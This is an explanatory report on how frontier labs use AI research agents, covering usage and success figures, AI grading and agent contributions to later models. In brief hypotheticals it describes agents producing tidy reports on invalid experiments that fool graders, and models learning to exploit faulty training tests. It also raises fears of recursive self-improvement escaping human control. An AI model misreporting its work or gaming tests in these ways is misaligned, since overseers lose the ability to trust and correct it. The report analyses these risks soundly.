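# Automated AI Research Agents Inside Frontier Labs

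## What research agents are and where they fit in building a model

The companies that build the most capable AI models now give AI systems much of the daily work of AI research. A research agent is an AI model that works through a research task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and a computing cluster. OpenAI's researchers use these agents throughout the day, often several at once. By August 2026, the agents together ran for more hours than the research staff worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Claude models write most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

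People still direct this work by setting priorities, judging which results deserve more effort, and deciding when to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI maintained in November 2026 that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Much of the activity is internal deployment, meaning that a company uses a model internally, often before or without releasing it publicly. Outsiders therefore see little of it directly and rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

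### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network vast amounts of text and code and has it predict the next word or word fragment. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on a large cluster of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

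Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a software bug. A grader scores each attempt, in this case by running the software's tests, and training adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. One base model can support several rounds of RL. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI built its reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o.

Alongside both stages, staff evaluate finished and half-finished models for skill, dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and use the results to decide what to change. Real training is less orderly than this outline. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considered sorting research work by training stage when it wrote *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), but decided against it. Some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur at every stage, and others don't fit neatly into any.

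Most research consists of small improvements to this pipeline. Someone proposes a change, perhaps a new filter for the training data or a better way of grading attempts. Someone writes the code and tries the change on a small model, where a mistake wastes little compute. The team then checks whether the model really improved or the result was due to chance. If the gain holds up, they test the change at a larger scale, since an improvement in a small model can vanish in a big one. If it still helps, the change goes into a core training run, the expensive run that produces a model the company means to use.

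OpenAI's account of the process also includes the less visible work of writing evaluations that would reveal an improvement, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, and catching bugs and misaligned behaviour (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) during training. A failure in any of these tasks can delay all the others. So can a shortage of experiment compute, which is the processing power available for trying out ideas rather than training the final model.

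### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program, usually called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next command, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or runs out of time or budget.

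Suppose a researcher wants to test a change to a training recipe. The recipe sets a learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and raises it gradually over the first 1,000 steps. The researcher suspects that a gentler start, over 2,000 steps, would leave the model with a lower error at the end. An agent might handle the request like this:

1. The researcher asks for a comparison of the two settings on a small test model. The scaffold passes the request to the model.
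2. The model issues commands to search the codebase and open the file that holds the recipe. The scaffold returns the file's contents.
3. The model edits the file so that the length of the warm-up becomes a setting, and starts two short training runs on the cluster.
4. One run crashes for lack of memory. The error message goes back to the model, which reduces the amount of data per step in both runs and restarts them.
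5. The agent checks the logs at intervals. When the runs finish, it repeats each one from several random starting points, because chance alone can separate two runs of the same recipe.
6. The agent writes a short report with the final errors and a conclusion.

The researcher can intervene at any point while the agent is working on a task, by correcting it, redirecting it or taking over. How often people need to intervene is one rough measure of an agent's independence. A researcher might want to intervene at step 4. If the agent had reduced the data in only one of the two runs, the comparison would have been worthless, but the report could have looked the same.

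Anthropic uses a simplified version of this loop to test each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The goal and the measure of success are set in advance, so the task is much more clearly defined than most research.

An agent's workspace determines what it can reach. OpenAI's documentation for a December 2025 coding agent describes an isolated container, "effectively its own computer", with network access off by default. Work inside a lab often requires more access. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and let it test one setting after another on the live problem. Agents can also start other agents and give them parts of a job, so a single request from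 a researcher may start a whole group of them working.

### Doing a task and choosing it

Epoch AI's catalogue divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. O\*NET's own entries are far too broad for cataloguing AI research (one includes "Analyze problems to develop solutions"). The table shows the six phases, in the outline that OpenAI uses, alongside the warm-up example.

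| Phase | What it covers | In the warm-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Judging that the warm-up deserves a test at all |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Settling on two lengths, a small model and a measure of success |
| Build | Code and datasets | Editing the recipe |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Starting the runs, watching them, recovering from the crash |
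| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out whether the difference exceeds chance |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the report |

In the example, the researcher chose the goal, and the agent then did the building, the running and most of the analysis. Anthropic illustrates the same distinction with an engineer's career. A new engineer gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior engineers decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now handle the first two kinds of work but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

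OpenAI's records show a similar pattern. When the company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text in both January and August 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because counting text understates planning, whether by agents or people. A decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the code for a project may fill thousands of lines. Still, the pattern matches the expectations of researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), who thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

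Anthropic says people are still better at knowing which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. Both judgments come up during analysis, so the division between human and AI work does not fall neatly between "decide" and the other five phases. Epoch AI split the tasks that require this kind of "taste" especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. People also disagree about how much taste matters. Anthropic considers the objection that if choosing problems is what counts, Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive progress alone. It replies that great ideas arrive years apart, and that in between the field advances by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

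### From assistant to closed loop

Epoch AI rates how automated each task is on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective. It also warns that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble any human workflow, which a list of today's tasks would miss.

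People in the field use looser names for whole systems. An assistant helps with pieces of a task that a person is doing, as chatbots did in 2023 when engineers copied short snippets of code from them. An "intern", in OpenAI's usage, can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An automated researcher would take on whole projects, from the idea through the experiments to a finding, though OpenAI still describes its planned version as working under human supervision. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI article from October, called whole projects the obvious gap in what AI had shown it could do. In a closed loop, agents would build and train the next model themselves, and that model would do the same for its successor.

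Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. In "full" RSI, this happens without human researchers. Companies define the term differently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and says that no such system exists yet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, used it more loosely in an interview in late November 2026, when he credited RSI with much of the lab's recent progress and its faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own, and that he said people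 would keep oversight of it.

OpenAI is the company that has set dates for its goals. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the same dates. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) quotes Pachocki describing the end point as "a whole research lab in a data center".

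OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. Its definition of the goal includes no success rate or limit on human help, so the company had a lot of discretion in deciding when it had met it.

The other two companies are vaguer about timing. Anthropic gives no target date. It writes that full RSI is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. It thinks the more likely next stage is that AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, predicted that an automated researcher was "a few years away".

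OpenAI says it is pursuing the goal partly because an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers hope such systems will find new ways to make models follow human intentions, while many safety experts fear that other capabilities would improve faster and escape human control. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

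How worried or hopeful to be about research agents depends a good deal on how much they speed up AI research as a whole and whether people can trust what they produce. Counts of code and experiments are easy to collect, but OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind those counts, because the work that resists automation takes up more and more of researchers' effort and computing power remains limited. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing output for errors. Understanding and control both become harder when agents produce code and results faster than anyone can read them, and an error that reviewers miss may end up in the next model.

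## Usage and success records from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from the logs of their own research agents. OpenAI released figures on 6 September and 18 November 2026, and Anthropic released its figures in June and September. The logs cover the daily work of research staff, which outsiders cannot observe, but the companies decide what to count, how to count it and whether to publish the results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies" in its report *When AI Builds AI*.

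### Spending and running time

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents in dollars, valuing the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) at the list price developers pay to connect their software to its models through its API. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, the median was more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median for October was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Udinmwen put the heaviest users at up to $23,000.

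Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. OpenAI does not pay that amount, because it runs the models on its own computing capacity and list prices need not match its costs. The figure also depends on prices, so switching to a more expensive model raises it even if token use stays the same. "Researcher" here means any member of OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the logs cover most but not all of their agent use. Still, prices alone can hardly explain a rise from modest use to $2,400 a day within a year. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, thought the spending chart was the best illustration of how agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, "like pretty much everyone else" (Willison, 2026).

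OpenAI measures its agents' running time, which does not depend on price. It divides the total hours its agents run by eight to get agent-workdays, then compares these with the number of days people worked. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In November, the figure was 5.7. The Rundown AI describes this as an elevenfold increase, so the starting point must have been about half an agent-workday per human workday.

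The August figure is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running day and night, though *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) observes that it may sound like three extra researchers for each one on the payroll. Multiplying 3.1 by eight gives 24.8 hours of running time for each day that a person works, and one agent running around the clock produces 24. If agents also run at weekends, the August total is less than one nonstop agent per researcher, because such an agent would log 168 hours against a person's 40-hour week, or 4.2 agent-workdays per human workday. The November figure works out at 45.6 hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock on weekdays.

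Agent use comes in bursts. By the time of the November report, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. OpenAI counts both the agents a researcher starts and the subagents those agents start, so a single request split among several subagents can be enough to reach four.

Running time can also misrepresent how much work an agent did. An agent that spends six hours retrying a broken command logs as much time as one that spends six hours fixing it, and a faster model that finishes the same job in three hours logs less. If a company counts waiting as running time, its agent-workdays also include time when no work was done. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input.

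*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the hours worked by the company's "interactive" agents outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. This ratio isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's for that month, so it doesn't show that Anthropic used agents twice as heavily. Anthropic's ratio compares one class of agent with its employees, while OpenAI's covers most agent use in its research organisation alone. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff therefore have a strong incentive to skim or skip much of that output.

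Median spending at OpenAI rose about fourfold between August and October, while average running time less than doubled between the two reports. Dividing a median by an average would be meaningless, but the gap may reflect a move to more expensive models, or the spread of heavy use from a few enthusiasts, who already dominated the average in August, to the median user.

### What researchers use the agents for

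Every category of agent work at OpenAI grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably over the period, while planning stayed minimal.

OpenAI has some evidence that the technical help is useful. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. This evidence is narrow and partly anecdotal, but it is harder to inflate than a token count because a researcher whose agent has failed to fix a problem still has to ask somebody.

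In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, even though the company had paused some training that summer. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose over the same period. The company's computing power also grew a lot, and researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments with or without agents. Agents also make it easier to test weak ideas. When setting up a test took a day, researchers would have dropped the least promising ones.

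In its November report, OpenAI lists research experiments and changed lines of code under "outputs", next to its capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The agents do produce these experiments and code changes, but for research as a whole, an experiment is closer to an input, since it uses computing power and is useful only if someone learns something from it.

### Code

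By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview.

Anthropic calculates the share by tracing merged lines of production code back to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and because the lines not attributed to Claude include lines in files that other software generated. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

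The amount of code grew along with Claude's share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a survey that March, its staff gave a median estimate half as large. The company also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count.

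If Claude wrote 80% of the code and a typical engineer now merges eight times as much as in 2024, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times what that engineer merged in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation for the increase, which is that engineers now mostly direct and review code rather than type it. Claude's true share must be higher than 80%, or automatically generated files must make up much of the rest, or both. A count that can include that much machine-generated text is a poor measure of how much thought went into the code.

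AI's share of code doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up engineers. If engineers write as much as before and AI supplies 90% of the total, there is ten times as much code, but the extra code is usually less useful because people tend to write what a project needs most first. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar objection in October 2025. It guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". The guess was about older models, but the objection also applies to newer ones.

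Some of the extra code is clearly useful but is weak evidence of time saved. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so the company did not save four years of staff time.

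Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more prolific engineers would also have raised Anthropic's output per person, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase because the same people produced more over time. The finding does not show how much the additional output was worth.

Epoch AI, whose task categories OpenAI used, has tried to measure engineers' output from the outside, using the public code repository for Codex. Three AI models from different companies read each pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that had gone into the product, and each estimated how long an experienced engineer, working alone without AI, would need to reproduce it. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

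Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained at least 24 hours' worth of such work, which no one could do by hand in a day and still sleep. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that baseline is shaky because it comes from only 101 working days, and the share fell to 0.7% in the following quarter. The later rise from 1% at the end of 2025 to 5% and then 8% is better supported, with several hundred working days behind each figure.

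Epoch AI treats its figure for hours as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. Its data also come from a software product rather than the code that trains OpenAI's models, so they bear on research only indirectly.

### Success rates

How often an agent finishes what a researcher asked for is a more useful thing to know than how long it ran. OpenAI estimates this with another AI agent, which it calls a classifier. The classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long a person would need for them. The November report gave these rates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

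| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates at least doubled in seven months. In October, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in each group.

In September, OpenAI had also reported rising success rates for January to July, but it counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in. Those rates therefore can't be combined with the unaided ones into a single trend. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention.

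Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs that researchers gave them, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and its code has to keep many expensive chips busy without changing the model's answers. The gap probably exists because a training run produces a steady stream of numbers that an agent can compare with expected values, while a flaw in inference code may appear only under heavy load.

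Because of this gap, a success rate can also rise when agents have not improved. Suppose that in March researchers delegate 30 checks on training runs and 70 pieces of inference code. With success rates of 79% and 25%, the agents complete about 41 of the 100 tasks. By October the researchers have learned what agents are bad at, so they delegate 70 checks and 30 pieces of inference code. The same agents now complete about 63 tasks, and the overall rate has risen by 22 points because the researchers chose easier work for them.

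Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person does not solve the problem, because a check on a training run and a piece of inference code might each take three hours and so fall in the same group. OpenAI acknowledged that its mix of tasks had changed and that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

A shift towards harder tasks could also make the agents' progress look smaller than it is. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. One correction is to calculate October's success rate for each type of task and average those rates, weighted by March's mix of tasks. Another is to test the October agents on the March tasks. Either would separate the agents' improvement from the researchers' better judgement about when to use them, although that judgement is also useful to the company.

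Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. The success rate on open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can make these rates fluctuate in the short term.

Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% success rates do not show which company's agents are better, because the staff, the tools and the definitions of success all differ. Open-ended problems also vary in length, and one might take a person half an hour while another takes a week.

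Anthropic also reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, including on the hardest tasks. This could be because Claude's work has improved or because staff read it less carefully, which is plausible given that they cannot keep up with what their agents write.

### AI as the grader

Both companies rely on AI to grade the work. Anthropic uses Claude to judge Claude's sessions, and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. There are too many sessions for people to realistically grade them all by hand. But an AI grader works from the record of a session, which can be misleading.

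A grader who reads a session can mistake failed work for a success. If the agent in the warm-up example had reduced the data in only one of the two runs, the comparison would have been invalid, but a busy researcher might have accepted the tidy report without noticing. The grader would then see a finished task and no correction. A grader could also count sound work as a failure if the researcher asked for changes only because they had changed their mind.

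The size of the error depends on two rates. Let *s* be the true share of successes, *a* the chance that the grader passes a real success, and *b* the chance that it passes a failure. The published rate is then:

published rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose that half of all tasks truly succeed, and the grader passes 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The published success rate is then 57.5%. If a new model does no better work but writes more convincing reports, so that the grader passes 40% of the failures, the published rate rises to 67.5%. This is more worrying when the grader is from the same model family, because it may miss the same mistakes while grading that the model missed while working. People could estimate both pass rates by checking a random sample of sessions themselves, but they would have to repeat the check for each new model.

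OpenAI calculates the success rate only from tasks for which the classifier can find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of what actually happened. This should reduce the number of confident wrong grades, but leaving out the uncertain cases means the published rate may differ from the true rate by an unknown amount. For example, if the classifier settled 60 of 100 tasks and graded half of those as successes, the published rate would be 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all 40 unsettled tasks failed, to 70%, if they all succeeded.

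The unsettled tasks are unlikely to be a random selection. Code that passes its tests has a clear outcome, while an analysis of why a model behaves strangely, or a session that a frustrated researcher abandons halfway, often doesn't. If agents do worse on unsettled tasks, excluding them overstates the agents' success rate. The trend can also shift if the share of unsettled tasks changes from month to month.

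OpenAI also drops any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it removes the rarest kinds of work, which may include some of the hardest. Anthropic requires a session to *clearly* succeed, which seems to bias results in the opposite direction because doubtful sessions count against Claude.

The time labels are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's study of the Codex repository, the three models agreed closely on which changes would take longer than others, but much less on how long they would take. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. OpenAI's time groups double in width, from two to four hours and then four to eight, so a disagreement of that size, such as three hours versus seven and a half, can easily move a task into the next group.

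This makes it risky to conclude from OpenAI's rates that agents can do nearly half of what a person does in three hours. The change over time is more trustworthy than the labels, if the same method produced all the estimates.

### Anthropic's automation index

A success rate covers only the tasks that people give to agents, not the work they do themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic tried to cover both with an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power.

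The index uses Epoch AI's six automation levels:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do the task without AI |
| 1 | AI plays some part, but less than at level 2 |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person leads and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large pieces under close direction |
| 4 | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with no need for human involvement |

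Anthropic calls the stages "no AI involvement", "AI assists", "AI collaborates", "AI leads" and "fully autonomous". "AI leads" is level 4 and "fully autonomous" is level 5. "AI assists" and "AI collaborates" best match the descriptions of levels 2 and 3. Anthropic illustrates its approach with a broken pipeline that Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests before asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

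Anthropic built the index from a list of about 15,000 model-development tasks its staff do, which it drew from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. It organised the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned an automation level.

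Claude led about 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, so at least 64% was at "collaborates" itself. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

The percentages are shares of human working time, not of the number of tasks. Each is the total hours for tasks that AI leads, divided by the total hours for all tasks. For example, people at a small lab might spend 20 hours a week watching training runs, 50 writing code and 30 deciding what to do. If AI comes to lead only the first of these three tasks, its share is 20%, not a third.

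The index depends heavily on which hours go into that sum. Once an agent leads the watching, people might spend only two hours a week on it. If the work is weighted by the time people still spend on it, AI would lead two hours out of 82, or about 2%, and the index would shrink as automation succeeded. Weighting by the time people would need without AI avoids this, but it requires estimates for work that nobody does by hand any more, and those have the same problems as the time estimates that Epoch AI tested.

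The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months also depends on where the line falls between levels 3 and 4. A task adds nothing to the headline figure while AI does large pieces of it under close direction, but it counts in full once the grader decides that a general request is enough. AI can improve gradually at many tasks and still cross that line on them within a few months of one another. Publishing the average level across all tasks alongside the headline figure would show how much of the jump came from the threshold.

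The grader also has to tell "close direction" from a "general request" using written traces, and two careful people could disagree about that. The traces may also skew the list of tasks, because debugging leaves a long trail of messages and code, while a decision to drop a research direction might be made over lunch and appear in Slack as a single line, if at all. If so, the index gives too little weight to the work that people still lead. If the July list was also used for February, it would also miss any work that people had stopped doing in between.

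A high index would not prove that the work is good, because Level 4 describes only who does most of a task, and an agent can do most of a task badly. OpenAI's success rate also does not measure what share of all its research agents handle. A lab's agents could succeed at nearly everything people give them while people still do most of the research.

Outsiders may eventually be able to check some of these figures. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and let them monitor key measures such as this one. An evaluator could then take a random sample of the tasks that Claude supposedly leads and ask the people responsible how much they had to do themselves.

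## Agent work that went into later models

Some of an agent's work contributes to the next model, but counts of tasks and lines of code do not show which work does. An agent can repair a failed training run or speed up the training code. It can build the tests researchers use to decide which version of a model to keep. It can also produce training data or come up with the idea for a change.

Some of these routes shape the model more than others. When an agent repairs a training run, the company gets roughly the same model sooner. Faster code saves time or money, which the company can spend on a bigger run. Training material and new ideas change what the model learns. Evaluations affect the model indirectly, since a bad one can lead a team to keep the wrong version.

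### Repaired training runs

In Anthropic's most detailed example, Claude investigated an upgrade that had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little besides some text and access to the cluster. By changing one setting at a time, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, which engineers normally turn on to get more information about a fault. Claude then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days.

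Claude could stop the crashes and bring them back by changing a single flag, which identified the setting responsible. If it had changed five settings at once, nobody would have known which one caused the crashes. Anthropic does not describe a human review, but an engineer could check the diagnosis without relying on Claude's account by running a job with the flag on and then with it off.

Later models benefited because the jobs could run again. Anthropic does not say which models the jobs belonged to. Tens of thousands of jobs cannot all have been core training runs, so most were probably experiments or small parts of larger runs. The time saved may also have been less than two days of research, since engineers can sometimes undo an upgrade while they look for the fault.

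In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), OpenAI made a broader claim, calling the model "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Staff ran early versions of it as ordinary agents to improve the training and support the deployment of later versions; the model did not rewrite its own parameters.

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns throughout it. Codex also analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that helped researchers see how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones. OpenAI says this sped up its teams considerably, but it gives no figure for the time saved and no example of a training bug that Codex found.

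The news article *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* said that headlines claiming Codex had built itself were overstated, and pointed out that some other software companies already used AI for debugging, deployments and test results. The tasks were ordinary, but OpenAI's case was different because its product is itself used for debugging, so doing these tasks better can improve the tool that does them.

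### Faster code and more reliable services

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that combines Gemini language models with automatic evaluators to find better algorithms. Engineers supply a starting program and a way to score new versions. The language models propose edits, the evaluators run and score each edited program, and the best programs go into the prompt for the next round.

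One of AlphaEvolve's targets was matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up much of a training run. The matrices are too big for a chip's fastest memory, so software splits them into blocks, and a poor split leaves the chip idle while data loads. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them, which the company reported made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because the improved code accounted for only about 5% of training time.

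Google DeepMind could automate this search because the results were easy to check. Every valid way of splitting the matrices gives the same answer, apart from rounding, and a timer shows which is fastest. Few research questions are this easy to check. To find out whether a new data filter produces a better model, for example, someone has to train a model with it.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. This could help later models only indirectly, by freeing chips for other work.

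The 800 fixes that Claude shipped at Anthropic in April 2026 have an even weaker link to later models. They reduced errors in the API, which serves finished models, and Anthropic does not connect them to any training run. Claude's advantage was that it could handle a lot of unfamiliar code. Anthropic says fixing other people's bugs is slow and painstaking for humans because they struggle to keep so much context in their heads.

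One engineer oversaw the work, though Anthropic doesn't say how closely anyone read the individual fixes. The thousandfold drop in errors is better evidence of success than a report from Claude would be, as long as the fixes removed the faults and didn't just stop the software from reporting them.

Anthropic now also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge. The company tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs.

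OpenAI engineers used Codex to adapt the scaffold around GPT-5.3-Codex. It helped them find bugs in how the scaffold assembled the model's input and work out why the system rarely reused earlier computations. During the launch, the model also adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell. None of this changed the model's parameters, though it could make the product work better. Infrastructure improvements also made the model 25% faster for Codex users, but OpenAI does not say how much of that gain came from Codex's work.

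### Evaluation

GPT-5.3-Codex also helped OpenAI measure its own performance. During early testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did each time a user gave it an instruction. The model wrote several simple classifiers, programs that search text for fixed patterns, to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how much progress it made. It ran them over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that it made more progress per turn while asking fewer questions.

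This kind of pattern matching makes obvious mistakes. A classifier that counts "great" as praise will misread "great, now it's broken again". Fewer questions could mean that the agent understood its users better, or that it guessed more often. OpenAI does not say whether anyone compared the classifiers' results with a sample of sessions read by hand, though this check would have taken little effort. The rules are short enough for a researcher to read, so they are easier to audit than an AI grader's scores.

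In another case, the new model behaved so differently from its predecessors that its test results were unusual and counterintuitive. A data scientist worked with GPT-5.3-Codex to build new data pipelines and charts, and Codex then summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes. A person took part throughout, but properly checking such a summary takes far longer than producing it.

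This kind of work affects a later model if the team acts on it, for instance by training the model to ask more questions. OpenAI does not say what its staff changed in response to either analysis.

### Training material

Agents can also make training material for later models. An agent might create an RL task by inserting a bug into a working program and writing tests that pass only when the bug is gone. If the tests are faulty, the next model could learn to exploit the fault, so errors in this material can directly affect its behaviour.

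None of the cases above involves training material. Kavukcuoglu listed generating training data among the ways AI helps Google DeepMind's researchers, but the statement is too general to trace a dataset from an agent to a particular Gemini model.

### Where the ideas for the Astra models came from

OpenAI's November report included interviews with staff about two recent models. According to The Rundown AI, the staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. All later training builds on pretraining, so an improvement there can affect everything the model does.

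These accounts may make the change between the two models look more sudden than it was. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, RL and alignment. The median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, so agents could not have contributed much to the older ideas, however capable they had become by the time the model was finished. The interviews also covered only a sample of ideas, so agents may have contributed to others.

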